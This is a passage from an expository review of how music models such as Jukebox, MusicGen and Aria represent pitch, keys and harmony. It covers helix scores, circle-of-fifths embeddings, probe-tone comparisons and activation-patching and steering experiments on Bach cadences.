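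Components at octaves from the fundamental (¼, ½, 2, 4 and 8 times its frequency) generally raised the score, while those at ⅓, 3, 5, 6 and 7 times its frequency generally lowered it. The highest-scoring tone in Jukebox, at 7.744, had a fundamental and components at ½, 2, 4 and 8 times its frequency. A pure tone, which has a single frequency, scored 0.619. The Hammond organ's sound consists mainly of octave components, while the ocarina's is close to a pure tone, which fits their places at opposite ends of the ranking.

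Yagi and colleagues see agreement with human octave equivalence here, but the tones that give the clearest spiral already sound much like their octaves in frequency content. When the tone with components at ½, 1, 2, 4 and 8 moves up an octave, four of its five frequencies stay the same, so even a spectrogram of these tones would return almost to its starting point every twelve semitones. The spiral is weakest for pure tones, which share no frequencies with their octaves, so the model would have to add the octave relationship itself.

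People don't depend on shared harmonics to the same extent. In Jacoby and colleagues' main experiment, US participants matched pitch class even though the tones were pure. Harmonic overlap also wrongly predicts which notes should be equivalent. *Pitch chroma information is processed in addition to pitch height information* points out that a note shares more harmonics with the note an octave and a fifth above it than with the one two octaves above, so by this measure it should sound more like the former. On Shepard's helix, notes two octaves apart have the same angle, and notes an octave and a fifth apart are nearly opposite each other.

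### Two turns per octave

A high Helicality score doesn't guarantee that the spiral is the one psychologists describe, because the formula doesn't fix the rate of turning. The clean electric guitar had the second-highest score in Jukebox, 6.054, but its spiral makes two turns per octave. Each semitone advances the angle by 60 degrees, so C has the same angle as the F sharp six semitones above it, as well as the next C.

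Six semitones make a tritone, which is half an octave. Notes a tritone apart sit opposite each other on the human pitch-class circle. Acoustics Today describes experiments with tones designed to be ambiguous in height, in which listeners usually heard a pair as rising or falling according to which way round the circle was shorter. For a tritone, both ways are the same length. A spiral that puts these notes at the same angle does not match any of these accounts of human pitch.

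The number of turns in the spiral depends on the tone's harmonics. 八木 and colleagues found that synthetic tones with only octave components always gave one turn per octave. Of 13 clear spirals from tones with other harmonics, ten had two turns. The rate of turning hardly differed between layers for the same instrument, so it appears to depend on the sound and not on the layer.

Shared harmonics are a likely explanation. The third harmonic of a note coincides with the second harmonic of the note a fifth (seven semitones) above it. With one turn per octave, notes a fifth apart are 150 degrees apart, but with two turns they are only 60 degrees apart. Two turns therefore bring together notes whose harmonics overlap, though they also bring together notes a tritone apart, whose harmonics overlap much less. This explanation also fits one exception well. A tone with components at ⅓, 1 and 3 times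 the fundamental, each 19 semitones from the next, produced a spiral that turned about once every ten semitones. Two turns of that spiral take about 20 semitones, close to the spacing of the components.

Grouping notes by tritone helped one small network classify chords as major, minor, diminished or augmented. In that network, described in *Connectionist Representations of Tonal Music*, two of the four intermediate units gave nearly equal weights to notes a tritone apart. The network received each piano key as a separate input, so it also had to learn octave equivalence. Yagi and colleagues did not test whether Jukebox uses the guitar's second turn.

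### What else would beat random points

Yagi and colleagues count an instrument as having a helical structure if it scores above 0.371, the average for random points. All 92 instruments pass in both models, but so do all 137 synthetic tones, including the lowest-scoring one, at 0.583, and the pure tone, which they describe as not forming a helix. The threshold is too low to distinguish a helix from other kinds of order.

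A straight line would also pass, because the formula describes a line when the radius is zero. For notes in perfect ascending order along one axis, that line would explain 1 of the 3 units of variance, leaving an error of 2 and a Helicality of 0.5. But the researchers' search excluded this solution by requiring a starting radius of at least 0.7.

A smooth curve is harder to rule out. Neighbouring notes sound similar, so activations will probably change gradually from one semitone to the next even if the model doesn't treat notes an octave apart as related. PCA tends to turn gradual change into waves. In the ideal case, the first component completes half a cycle over the whole range, the second a full cycle, and the fifth two and a half cycles. A helix with one turn per octave needs three cycles over 36 notes, so the later waves can partly resemble it.

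By a rough calculation, gradual change alone could produce a Helicality of about 0.7. The calculation assumes that the three axes are ideal waves of a half, two and two and a half cycles. Within the limits that 八木 and colleagues set for synthetic tones, the spiral's height can account for nearly all of the first axis, and its turning part, with a radius that shrinks through zero, for about 0.6 of the 2 units on the other axes. That leaves an error of about 1.4, which gives the Helicality of 0.7. The limits for instruments were wider and would allow a slightly higher score. Gradual change alone could explain the pure tone's score and most of the ocarina's, and MusicGen's average of 1.16 is not far above 0.7. It cannot explain Jukebox's average of 2.28, let alone the Hammond organ's score.

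This is a known hazard of simplifying complex data. Dyer and Kording (2023) warn neuroscientists in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* that the patterns PCA produces can mislead. Giordano warns similarly in *Beware of circles* about a method psychologists use to turn similarity ratings into maps. Choosing the best of many projections and layers is a smaller problem here, since even the highest of 100 random sets scored only 0.411. A better baseline would put random smooth curves through the same PCA, selection and fitting.

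### Transformer, tokens or sound

Yagi and colleagues leave open whether the spiral originates in the transformer or in earlier stages. The audio tokens the transformer receives could already contain it. They also cite earlier work that obtained a pitch helix directly from recordings, without a music model. However, Jukebox's average Helicality peaks in the deeper layers, and its Helicality for the best synthetic tones peaks around layers 50 to 56 of 72. The transformer may build the spiral there, or it may only make an existing one prominent enough to appear among the top five components. Running the same analysis on the compressed audio and on a spectrogram would help distinguish these possibilities.

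Grasse and Tata provide evidence that exposure to music is not enough to produce octave equivalence. They tested five networks: the music encoder MERT, three speech networks and a classifier of everyday sounds. Using 36 notes on 30 instruments, they measured how much each network's activations differed between every pair of notes. They then compared the results with two ideal patterns, one in which the difference depends only on pitch height and one in which it depends only on pitch class. All five networks reflected pitch height, and none showed octave equivalence. This was true even of MERT, which was trained partly to predict a constant-Q spectrogram that did show octave equivalence. MERT's activations for notes a fifth apart were slightly more similar than expected, perhaps because the notes' harmonics overlap.

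They then trained two of the speech networks further on 460 hours each of speech and music, using the same kind of gap-filling task as before. Octave equivalence still did not appear. It appeared when they trained the networks to transcribe piano recordings, even though each of the 88 piano keys had its own label and nothing in the labels showed that two Cs share a name. Training on speech recognition did not produce it. Grasse and Tata conclude that octave equivalence develops when a musical task requires it, but they tested only one such task, and only on piano music with several notes at a time.

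This doesn't contradict the results for Jukebox and MusicGen, which are different networks trained on a different task. The methods also differ in what they can detect. Grasse and Tata compared whole activations, in which strong differences in pitch height can hide a weak octave pattern. Yagi and colleagues selected three components and gave them equal weight, so a clear spiral may account for only a small part of the difference between notes in the model. Applying Grasse and Tata's comparison to Jukebox would show how large that part is.

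## The circle of fifths and listeners' sense of key in models trained on notes and chords

A network can learn some relationships between keys without receiving any sound, or even any notes. Several research groups have trained small networks on sequences of chord names and found that the networks arranged the chords in a circle of fifths, with C major between F major and G major. The names don't tell a network which notes a chord contains, so it learns only which chords tend to occur near each other.

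### How counting neighbours produces a circle

Most of these networks use word2vec, a method from language processing. It represents each word, or here each chord, as a list of numbers called an embedding, which starts out random. In the skip-gram version, the network is trained to predict the chords just before and after a given chord in a sequence. In effect, training moves embeddings closer together when their chords occur together and pushes them apart when the chords are paired at random.

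Suppose a collection has twelve songs, one in each major key, and each song uses only its tonic, subdominant and dominant chords. The song in C major has the chords C, F and G, and the song in G major has G, C and D. The chords C and G therefore occur together in two songs, C and D in one, and F and D in none. The table gives the number of songs that contain both chords of each pair.

| | F | C | G | D |
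|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | – | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 2 | – | 2 | 1 |
| G | 1 | 2 | – | 2 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 2 | – |

Each of the twelve major chords shares two songs with each chord a fifth away, one with each chord two fifths away, and none with the rest. Because the fifths form a circle, the full table wraps around from the last chord to the first.

If the network has only two numbers for each chord, it has to find the flat arrangement that best reproduces these counts. One candidate is a circle on which each step of a fifth turns by 30 degrees. Others make k turns instead of one, so that each step covers 30k degrees. The strength of each pattern in the table is the sum of the counts, each multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the two chords:

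λ(k) = 2 × [2 cos(30k°) + 1 cos(60k°)]

The factor of 2 accounts for the neighbours on both sides of each chord. One turn gives 4.46, two turns give 1, and three or more give negative values. The network therefore does best by placing the chords once round a circle, in order of fifths. Replacing the chord names with arbitrary codes would not change the result.

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, tested this explanation on about 24,000 chords from 371 Bach chorales. They compared how often two chords x and y occur within three chords of each other, P(x,y), with what chance would predict from their separate frequencies, P(x)P(y):

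M(x,y) = [P(x,y) − P(x)P(y)] / ½[P(x,y) + P(x)P(y)]

Real music is only slightly less regular than the twelve songs. When Storan and colleagues replaced each value in the table with the average over all pairs related in the same way in other keys, the averages accounted for 83% of the variation. They then calculated a circle by assuming a slightly stricter version of this symmetry between keys, and it matched the embeddings of the 24 major and minor chords with an average cosine similarity of 0.98 out of 1. Symmetry between keys would also allow a circle with C next to C sharp, but Bach's chorales produce the circle of fifths because chords a fifth apart often occur together.

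Storan and colleagues also found the circle in ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, with a similarity of 0.91. They calculated the expected positions from the model's own activations, not from chord counts, so the result shows that ChordBERT treats all keys much alike but is weaker evidence that co-occurrence causes the circle.

A similar effect occurs in language. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, showed that how often two months occur together in text depends on the time between them, and proved that this leads word embeddings to place the months in a circle. The circle remained even when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months. They attribute this to an underlying variable, presumably the time of year, that also affects which other words occur. The circle of fifths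 could be similarly robust, because a piece's key affects nearly everything in the piece.

### Circles found from 2017 to 2021

In *JamBot*, an early example, Brunner, Wang and colleagues (2017) built a music generator using 100,000 songs. They represented each bar by its three most frequent notes and gave each distinct chord an arbitrary number. They then trained a recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward, to predict the next chord. The network represented each chord with ten numbers, called an embedding. When the researchers reduced these embeddings to two dimensions, the major chords formed a circle in the exact order of fifths.

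The circle disappeared when JamBot's network was trained on "shifted" songs, which had all been moved to C major or its relative minor so that the generator had only one key to learn. Shifting would turn the twelve songs in the example into twelve copies of the same song with C, F and G. These three chords would all co-occur equally often, and F sharp would never appear. After shifting, the network's vocabulary of the 50 most common chords no longer included every chord on the circle. Chords with two notes in common still had similar embeddings.

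In *From Context to Concept*, Chuan, Agres and Herremans (2018) trained word2vec on music without chord labels. They split 23,178 pieces from eight genres into one-beat slices, recorded the pitch classes in each slice, and trained the model on the 500 most common slices, keeping the pieces in their original keys. In the resulting embeddings, the C major chord was closer to G major, F major and A minor than to E flat major, D flat major or G minor, as theory would suggest. They also transposed Bach preludes into other keys and found that the average embeddings of two versions were more similar the closer their keys were on the circle of fifths. Even random embeddings would produce some of this effect in the preludes, because a piece in C major and its copy in G major have many slices in common.

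Another of their results is weaker evidence for the circle of fifths than it looks. Chuan and colleagues drew an arrow from the embedding of each tonic chord to that of its dominant, and compared the arrows for different keys. For keys a fifth apart, the angles between arrows all lay between 108.8 and 121.3 degrees, which they took as confirmation of the circle of fifths. But these arrows share a chord, as the arrow from F to C ends where the arrow from C to G begins. If the three embeddings were equally long and unrelated, the angle would be 120 degrees, whereas on a flat circle of fifths it would be 30. The shared chord would also explain why they found no pattern for arrows from the tonic to the relative minor chord, which have no chord in common.

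Lahnala, Kambhatla and colleagues (2021), in *Chord Embeddings*, trained word2vec on 88,874 songs from a website where guitarists post chords. They found circles of fifths for major chords, minor chords and two kinds of four-note chord. Relative chords such as C major and A minor were also close together, though less so for rare chords. They explain the pattern by the fact that a key's tonic, subdominant and dominant often appear in the same contexts. The embeddings also reflected spelling. Sharp and flat names for the same chord were often close, but sharps and flats were consistently on opposite sides of the map. Both names refer to the same sound on a guitar, so this difference must come from how people write the chords down.

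Networks that receive notes can form a circle of fifths in another way, because neighbouring keys on the circle share six of their seven notes. Sadek and Bakarji (2026), in *The Circle of Fifths as Latent Geometry in Bach's Well-Tempered Clavier*, trained a network to compress and reconstruct Bach's preludes and fugues, and its internal representations of the keys formed a circle of fifths. Relative keys were more than three times closer than other pairs of major and minor keys. A simple count of pitch classes would also put relative keys close together, so the network could produce this result without representing a tonic.

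### Beethoven, the Beatles and twelve copies of each piece

The studies of JamBot and the guitar chords judged their circles by eye, but Ebrahimzadeh, Bernardes and Stober (2026) measured theirs in *Emergent Tonal Structure in Learned Chord Embeddings*. They used experts' chord labels for the first movements of Beethoven's 32 piano sonatas and a collection of labelled Beatles songs. They simplified all chords to 24 major and minor ones, which left 9,542 chords by Beethoven and 13,470 by the Beatles. They trained skip-gram networks on each collection twice, once in the original keys and once with every sequence copied into all twelve keys.

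Their ordering error measures how far the order of the chords around a two-dimensional map departs from the circle of fifths, and is 0 if the order is perfect. Template correlation compares the distances between all pairs of chords in the full embeddings with those on an ideal circle, and is 1 if both sets of distances rank the pairs identically. Each cell gives the result for major chords, then minor chords.

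| Training data | Ordering error | Template correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Beethoven, original keys | 0.007 / 0.007 | 0.736 / 0.793 |
| Beethoven, all twelve keys | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.868 / 0.958 |
| Beatles, original keys | 0.000 / 0.111 | 0.769 / 0.594 |
| Beatles, all twelve keys | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.914 / 0.780 |

Copying the data into all keys made the circle more regular. This is compatible with the JamBot result, because JamBot's shift removed the differences between keys, whereas copying makes every key equally common.

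The networks trained on the original keys provide better evidence about music. As Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues acknowledge, copying the pieces into every key makes the statistics identical across keys, so the researchers introduced some of the regularity themselves. The same caution applies to Aria, which also learned from shifted pieces. But even without copying, the major chords were almost perfectly ordered in both collections.

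Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues also tested whether the order of the chords mattered. They averaged the embeddings of each key's chords to get a centre for the key, and measured how often a chord from the key was closer to this centre than a chord from outside the key. Guessing would give 0.5. For Beethoven in all twelve keys, the result was 0.93 for major keys and 0.89 for minor. When they shuffled the chords within each sequence, the result stayed at about 0.92 and the circle remained. When they shuffled chords across the whole collection, the result fell to 0.46 for major keys and 0.58 for minor. The circle therefore depends on which chords appear in the same passage and hardly at all on their order. For a musician, by contrast, the order determines whether G and C chords close a phrase in C major.

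### Tonal tension

To estimate how tense a chord sounds to listeners, Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues measured how far each chord's embedding was from the centres of the keys that the passage might be in:

T(t) = Σ p(K) · d(c, m_K)

Here c is the embedding of the chord at position t, m_K is the centre of key K, d is the distance between them, and p(K) is the estimated probability of that key, given up to eight chords from the start of the passage. A chord that fits the likely keys gets a low value.

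They compared this approach with listeners' average ratings of tension in 12 short chord progressions from an earlier study. They combined the measure above with the distance from the last three chords and two hand-designed terms, one for repetition and one for resolution, and fitted the weights to the ratings. The correlation with the ratings was 0.473. When they predicted each progression using weights fitted to the other eleven, it was 0.406, which corresponds to about 16% of the variation in the ratings.

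This is a weak match with listeners' perception, and the embeddings account for only part of it, since the two hand-designed terms made up 45% of the total weight. The correlation exceeded 0.6 on seven of the progressions. In one progression where the model failed to match the ratings, they changed sharply but its estimate did not. Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues suspect that listeners were responding to features that chord labels omit, such as which note is in the bass.

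### Krumhansl and Kessler's probe tones

Psychologists can measure a listener's sense of key more directly. In the probe-tone experiment that Carol Krumhansl and Edward Kessler published in 1982, listeners heard a short context that established a key, such as a scale, a chord or three chords ending on the tonic. They then heard another note, the probe, and rated how well it fitted the context. The probes covered all twelve pitch classes. To keep pitch height from influencing the ratings, each note consisted of five pure tones spread over five octaves, with the volume tapering off towards the lowest and highest. The listeners had an average of 11 years of formal musical education.

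After a C major context, the average rating on a seven-point scale was 6.35 for C, 5.19 for G and 4.38 for E. The other notes of the scale had the next highest ratings, and the five notes outside it scored between 2.2 and 2.6. Krumhansl and Kessler also collected ratings after each chord of longer sequences, most of which changed key. Listeners had a stronger sense of key than the latest chord alone would give them, and they adjusted to a new key sooner if it was closely related to the old one.

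Cancino-Chacón, Grachten and Agres (2017), in *From Bach to the Beatles*, gave the short contexts to recurrent networks trained to predict the next slice of a constant-Q spectrogram. The training data was either 4.5 hours of Bach's keyboard music, transposed into twelve versions, or 179 Beatles songs in their original keys. The networks could not rate notes, so the researchers measured how closely a network's prediction after each context resembled each of the twelve probes.

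| Training music | Correlation with major-key ratings | Correlation with minor-key ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Bach | 0.915 | 0.940 |
| The Beatles | 0.900 | 0.885 |

These figures are high, but each depends on only twelve notes, and a crude rule does equally well for major keys. The rule gives two points to each note of the tonic chord, one to each other note of the scale and none to the rest. Its scores have a correlation of about 0.92 with Krumhansl and Kessler's major-key ratings. The networks could therefore score this well by dividing the notes roughly into these three groups. Their scores don't show that the networks reproduce finer differences, such as listeners' clear preference for the tonic over the other notes of its chord.

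A network could also score well by predicting that the notes of the context would continue. Cancino-Chacón and colleagues tried to prevent this during training by giving very little weight to moments when the sound barely changed. They did not report how well simply repeating the context would have scored.

They also found that the networks that predicted music best all correlated strongly with listeners' ratings, but so did some that predicted badly. Shuffling the training slices within each piece, which leaves the overall mix of notes intact, noticeably worsened both the predictions and the correlation with ratings for Bach but had less effect for the Beatles. A sense of key thus seems necessary but not sufficient for good prediction.

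Some of the agreement probably comes from how often each note occurs in Western music. Notes that listeners rate highly in a key also tend to occur often in pieces in that key. *A Multidimensional Model for Quantifying Tonal Strength* (2026) describes a widely used method of finding a piece's key, which compares how much of each pitch class the piece contains with Krumhansl and Kessler's ratings, transposed to all 24 keys. A network trained on Western music can learn the same frequencies. The match shows that those pieces contain enough information to recover something like a key, but it doesn't show that the networks follow a key over time as listeners do, because they were given only the short contexts and not the longer sequences in which the key changed.

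No one appears to have published a probe-tone test of Jukebox, MusicGen or Aria. In *MEX*, Bjare, Kim and colleagues (2026) say that deep networks' ability to predict human expectations in music with several simultaneous notes is largely untested. Their new benchmark has no probe-tone task, but it compares models with listeners' brain activity. They used two transformers that predict compressed audio to calculate the surprise and uncertainty at each moment of 18 sung melodies. Adding these measures to loudness slightly improved predictions of listeners' electrical brain activity, but only some of the improvements remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

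Running the classic experiment on Aria would be fairly simple, since the model already gives a probability for each possible next note. Researchers could play it a cadence and add up the probabilities for each pitch class. But a note can fit a key well without being likely to come next, so they would have to allow for that difference between the two tasks.

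## What a piano model knows at a Bach cadence

Silberschein and colleagues tested Aria with cadences, comparing its behaviour with music theory rather than with listeners' ratings. They changed single notes in pieces by Bach, recorded how Aria continued them, and then intervened in its activations. Their study is the most direct causal test of harmony in a music model so far.

A cadence is a pattern of melody and chords that ends a phrase. Peterson, in *Introduction to Harmony, Cadences, and Phrase Endings*, distinguishes authentic cadences, which move from the dominant chord (V) to the tonic (I) and sound conclusive, from half cadences, which stop on the dominant and sound unfinished. In a deceptive cadence, the dominant leads to the submediant (vi) instead. In C major, a G chord is then followed by A minor, which shares two of its three notes with the expected C major chord. Kim, Kim and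 colleagues (2019), in *Change in left inferior frontal connectivity with less unexpected harmonic cadence*, put the probability that a tonic follows a dominant at 0.752, compared with 0.106 for a submediant. When they asked people to sort endings by whether the final chord was the tonic, submediant or supertonic, music students were right more than 90% of the time and other participants less than 80%.

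Much of the dominant's pull towards the tonic comes from its middle note. In C major this is B, the leading note, which lies a semitone below C. The scale of C minor has a B flat instead, which would make the dominant a minor chord, so Peterson tells students to raise it to B. Bach usually did the same. *Computational music analysis from first principles* (2024) automatically analysed 371 of his chorales and found that major chords in minor keys fall mostly on the fifth note of the scale.

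### Lowering one note

Silberschein and colleagues used software to find authentic cadences in Bach's chorales, which are four-voice hymn settings. They cut each piece off at the end of the dominant chord and made a second version in which the chord's middle note was a semitone lower. In C major, this turns G, B and D into G, B flat and D. Everything before the altered note stayed the same. This produced 184 pairs of phrases from major chorales and 91 from minor ones. Aria then continued each phrase three times.

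In the major chorales, 87.5% of Aria's continuations of the original phrases went to the tonic chord, compared with 51.4% for the edited phrases. Many of the other continuations went to the submediant. In the minor chorales, about 60% of continuations of the original phrases went to the minor tonic, and the edit substantially reduced that share too.

The tonic remained the most common ending in major, so the earlier part of the phrase still influenced the outcome. Theory predicts the drop for a dominant without its leading note, but the edit changes several things at once. B flat doesn't belong to C major, and Bach rarely wrote a minor dominant, so the edited phrases may be unusual enough to make Aria's continuations less predictable. The edit also changes the voice leading, the movement of individual voices from one chord to the next, by removing the semitone step from B to C. *The Impact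 of Voice Leading and Harmony on Musical Expectancy* describes an experiment that separated the effects of voice leading and harmony on listeners by giving each chord sequence four endings, with good or poor voice leading and good or poor harmony. Silberschein and colleagues did not separate them. Lowering the D of the G chord instead would be a useful control, because it also introduces a foreign note but keeps the B. If the tonic became just as rare, the missing leading note would not explain the drop.

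### Copying activations from one version to the other

Silberschein and colleagues then used activation patching to find where in the network the lowered note takes effect. From the run on the edited phrase, x′, they took the activation of one layer, ℓ, for the last symbol before the continuation. They then put it in place of the corresponding activation in the run on the original phrase, x:

ŷ = f(x; h_ℓ ← h_ℓ(x′))

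Here f is the model, h_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ, the arrow stands for the replacement, and ŷ is the resulting output. Each layer's activation was replaced separately.

They scored each patched run by its first note. Suppose the original phrase leads to C major (C, E, G) and the edited one to A minor (A, C, E). A run that begins with A is a success, because only the edited phrase's chord contains that note, and a run that begins with G is a failure. Runs that begin with C or E, which belong to both chords, or with a note from neither chord don't count. The score is the share of successes among the runs that count. If both phrases lead to the same chord, no run can count, so the score leaves out many of the edited phrases that still went to the tonic.

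Patching had little effect in layers 0 to 5, but an effect appeared around layer 6 and grew through layer 15. Silberschein and colleagues conclude that Aria's harmonic computation develops progressively from the middle layers.

Part of this growth follows from the method. Aria writes each note as three symbols, with the pitch in the first and the length in the last, so the first symbol it generates normally contains the pitch that determines the score. The top layer's activation for the last symbol of the phrase fixes the probabilities for that pitch. Copying that activation from the edited phrase therefore reproduces the edited phrase's probabilities, whatever the lower layers do.

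Scores are low in the early layers because the last symbol of the phrase gives the length of a note, which is the same in both versions, while the altered pitch is in an earlier symbol. At the bottom of the network, the two activations for the last symbol are identical, so swapping them changes nothing. The effect at layer 6 therefore shows roughly when information about the lowered note reaches the end of the phrase. Aria may have processed the altered chord in earlier layers, at the position of the altered note. Repeating the experiment at every position would show whether it did. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe such sweeps over positions and layers as typical of exploratory work.

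They also stress that patching traces only the difference between two inputs. If researchers replace "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in", they can find where a language model processes the landmark, but not where it represents that the sentence is in English. The two versions of a chorale share all their earlier bars, so patching cannot locate where the model represents the key those bars establish.

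The exact layer is also uncertain. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that yes-or-no scores can make a gradual change look sudden, and prefer to measure how strongly a model favours one answer over another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that different metrics and methods can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

Yu and Xia asked a similar question about ChatMusician and MuPT but switched connections off. Heimersheim and Nanda usually recommend patching instead, because a copied activation changes one chosen property and is more like what the network normally encounters. Still, on 963 excerpts from folk tunes, switching off the selected connections did more damage than switching off random ones in 95.6% of cases for ChatMusician and 75.4% for MuPT.

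Yu and Xia's models had an easier task than Aria, since the input included the name of every chord before the last. Per connection, those within a single chord name mattered most. When Yu and Xia tested MuPT on 98 Bach chorales, switching off the selected connections from the bass did less damage than switching off random ones. A human analyst would pay close attention to the bass, which often has the root of the chord, but MuPT could get the root from the chord names. Aria gets only the notes, so it could rely on the bass quite differently.

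### Probes for mode and key

Silberschein and colleagues trained linear probes to identify mode and key from Aria's activations at the last symbol of each bar, using 3,176 bars. Accuracy for mode rose from about 50% in the early layers to 82.1% around layers 8 and 9, then fell slightly. Accuracy for key stayed low until about layer 10 and reached 65.5% at layer 15. Only 18 of the 24 keys occur in the chorales, so guessing uniformly among them would be right 5.6% of the time. Silberschein and colleagues suggest that Aria establishes the mode first and then the specific tonic.

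This order is odd to a musician, because C major and A minor have the same scale, and a listener who calls a passage in that scale minor usually hears A as its centre. If all keys were equally common, a linear probe could not use a tally of pitch classes to identify the mode, just as it cannot use one to separate major from minor chords. The 82.1% therefore suggests that Aria computes more than a tally. But the chorales leave out six keys and may use the others unequally, as Silberschein and colleagues acknowledge, so a probe could learn that certain notes are more common in the minor pieces. The key probe also had to separate 18 classes with no more data than the mode probe had for two, which could partly explain why key seems to emerge later.

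The labels also give only the key of the whole chorale, but chorales often change key along the way. If a chorale in A minor spends two bars in C major and a probe outputs "C major" there, that counts as an error, so the 65.5% may understate how well Aria tracks the current key. Because of these key changes, Hadjeres, Pachet and Nielsen estimated the key of each bar separately when they built the chorale generator in *DeepBach* (2016). Even then, the key can be debatable. *Unsupervised Learning of Harmonic Analysis Based on Neural HSMM* (2024) gives an example in which both the reference analysis and a computer's analysis mark a change of key, although the chords also make sense without one.

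### Steering towards another key

A linear probe has one list of weights for each key. Subtracting the list for C major from the list for C minor gives a direction that separates the two. Silberschein and colleagues added such directions to Aria's activations while it continued major chorales:

h̃ = h + αv, where v = m · (w₁ − w₂) / ‖w₁ − w₂‖

Here h is the activation, w₁ and w₂ are the weights for the target and the original key, and m is the typical length of an activation at that layer. With α = 0.1, the added vector is a tenth as long as a typical activation. The researchers tried a range of strengths and reported the one with the largest harmonic effect.

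The last column of the table gives a statistical distance between Aria's continuations and Bach's chorales. For comparison, the distance between Bach's chorales and his fugues is 196.

| Steering | Layers | α | Effect on the ending | Distance from Bach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 81% on the tonic (I) | 80 |
| Towards the relative minor | 11–15 | 0.15 | 32% on the submediant (vi) | 85 |
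| Towards the parallel minor | 11–15 | 0.10 | 57% on the minor tonic (i) | 107 |
| Towards minor in general | 5–10 | 0.25 | tonic endings fall from 110 to 58, others scattered | not given |

The result for the parallel minor is good evidence that Aria's representation of key causally affects the music it writes. A small push produced the specific chord that theory predicts, and the music stayed closer to Bach's chorales than his own fugues are. Silberschein and colleagues did not report steering with random directions of the same length, but the third kind of steering partly makes up for this. That push was more than twice as strong, though in other layers, and it reduced the tonic endings without favouring any one chord, so not every disturbance makes the endings concentrate on C minor.

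The evidence for the relative minor is weaker. In C major, the submediant chord is A minor, which is the tonic of the relative minor but also the usual ending of a deceptive cadence. Anything that made a C major ending less likely could have made A minor, the next most common ending, more likely without a change of key.

The scattered endings show that a concept can be decodable from a model, as mode is from Aria, but only weakly used. Aria does distinguish major from minor, since steering from C major to C minor, which changes the mode and keeps the tonic fixed, worked well. But it makes little use of a general "minor" direction that applies to all keys at once. Such a direction doesn't specify whether the music should move to C minor, A minor or some other minor key, so the endings might scatter even if the direction worked. The probe may also have found a direction that correlates with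 mode in the chorales but has little influence on the notes.

### Why relative keys were harder to steer between

Steering towards the parallel minor needed a smaller push than steering towards the relative minor, and even at layer 12 alone it moved 76 of 118 endings towards the target key. Silberschein and colleagues attribute this to the distances between keys in Aria's activations. If C major and A minor are close together, the direction between them is ambiguous, whereas C major and C minor are easier to separate.

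Two more probes tested this. One merged each pair of relative keys into a single class, which reduced the 18 keys to 9 classes. The other merged parallel keys instead, which left 12.

| Probe | Classes | Accuracy from guessing | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All keys separate | 18 | 5.6% | 65.5% |
| Relative keys merged | 9 | 11.1% | 83.4% |
| Parallel keys merged | 12 | 8.3% | 65.3% |

The comparison slightly favours relative keys, because merging them leaves nine classes rather than 12, and fewer classes are easier to tell apart. All 18 keys also have their relative in the collection, but only 12 have their parallel, so merging parallel keys could not correct any errors for the other six. Neither difference explains a gap of 18 percentage points. If the original probe's errors had fallen evenly on the 17 wrong keys, merging relative keys would have removed one error in 17 and raised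 the accuracy from 65.5% to about 67.5%. Merging raised it to 83.4%. The original probe's most common errors were also between relative keys, such as F major and D minor.

Relative keys are therefore harder to tell apart in Aria's activations, at least for these chorales and labels. Some of the confusion may come from the labels, since minor chorales often pass through their relative major and a probe that detected this would be scored as wrong. The rest could come from the notes that relative keys share. Training the same three probes on a simple count of the notes in each bar would show how much Aria adds, but Silberschein and colleagues do not report this baseline.

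The distances between keys may not explain the difference in steering. The phrases all stopped on the dominant of the original key, and parallel keys normally share that chord. G major leads as naturally to C minor as to C major, and only the E in the tonic chord has to change to E flat. The usual dominant of A minor is E major, which the phrase did not contain. Repeating the steering with phrases that stop on a different chord would help separate the two explanations.

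Aria's arrangement of keys agrees with the way theorists group them by shared notes. The standard score for key-finding software, used in *End-to-End Musical Key Estimation Using a Convolutional Neural Network* (2017), also treats relative keys as closer than parallel ones, though less strongly. It gives 0.3 points for confusing relative keys and 0.2 for confusing parallel ones. The Aria study collected no judgements from listeners, so we don't know whether the arrangement also matches perception. Silberschein and colleagues point out that chorales are more restricted in their harmony than most music. Parallel keys might be closer together with a collection in which composers switch freely between C major and C minor.

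### Earlier interventions on MusicGen

Two studies in 2024 had tried to intervene on musical concepts in MusicGen, which is harder because the model works with compressed sound. Ma and Xia used single chords. Their linear probe had struggled with chord quality, but it did much better after they added directions for other musical concepts to the activations. Changing just one attention head (a unit that passes information between moments of the music) in each layer improved its accuracy significantly. The information about major and minor was therefore probably present, but in a form that a linear probe could not easily use. The improvement was in the probe's accuracy, so it doesn't show whether MusicGen relies on this information to generate chords.

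Vélez Vásquez, Pouw and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the inner mechanisms of large generative music models*, tested how changing components inside MusicGen affected the music it generated. They wrote 100 text prompts for each of four instruments and six genres. While MusicGen was generating guitar music, for example, they replaced the output of one component in one layer with that component's average output for the piano prompts. They then used a separate sound classifier to measure whether the result resembled a guitar less and a piano more.

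In all three sizes of MusicGen, the interventions weakened the original instrument or genre but largely failed to introduce the new one. They also changed other qualities of the sound. Instruments were easier to alter than genres, which Vélez Vásquez and colleagues attribute to the many features that make up a genre. Interventions in the first layer tended to be the least effective, perhaps because later layers could compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same problem in language models, where a backup component can largely replace one that researchers have disrupted.

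Silberschein and colleagues avoided some of these difficulties by copying a layer's whole activation from one phrase to another that differed in one note. They could also identify the resulting chords from the notes, without relying on another network to classify the sound. The change they sought in Aria's output was also much smaller, since moving one note by a semitone turns a major ending minor, while replacing a guitar with a piano alters the sound at every moment.

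## Features found in MusicGen without musical labels

Singh and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to sort MusicGen's activations into features before deciding what to look for, whereas the experiments on Aria started from concepts in harmony textbooks. Some of the features match familiar categories, such as taiko drums, but the researchers argue that others have no clear counterpart in music theory or even in ordinary language.

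### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

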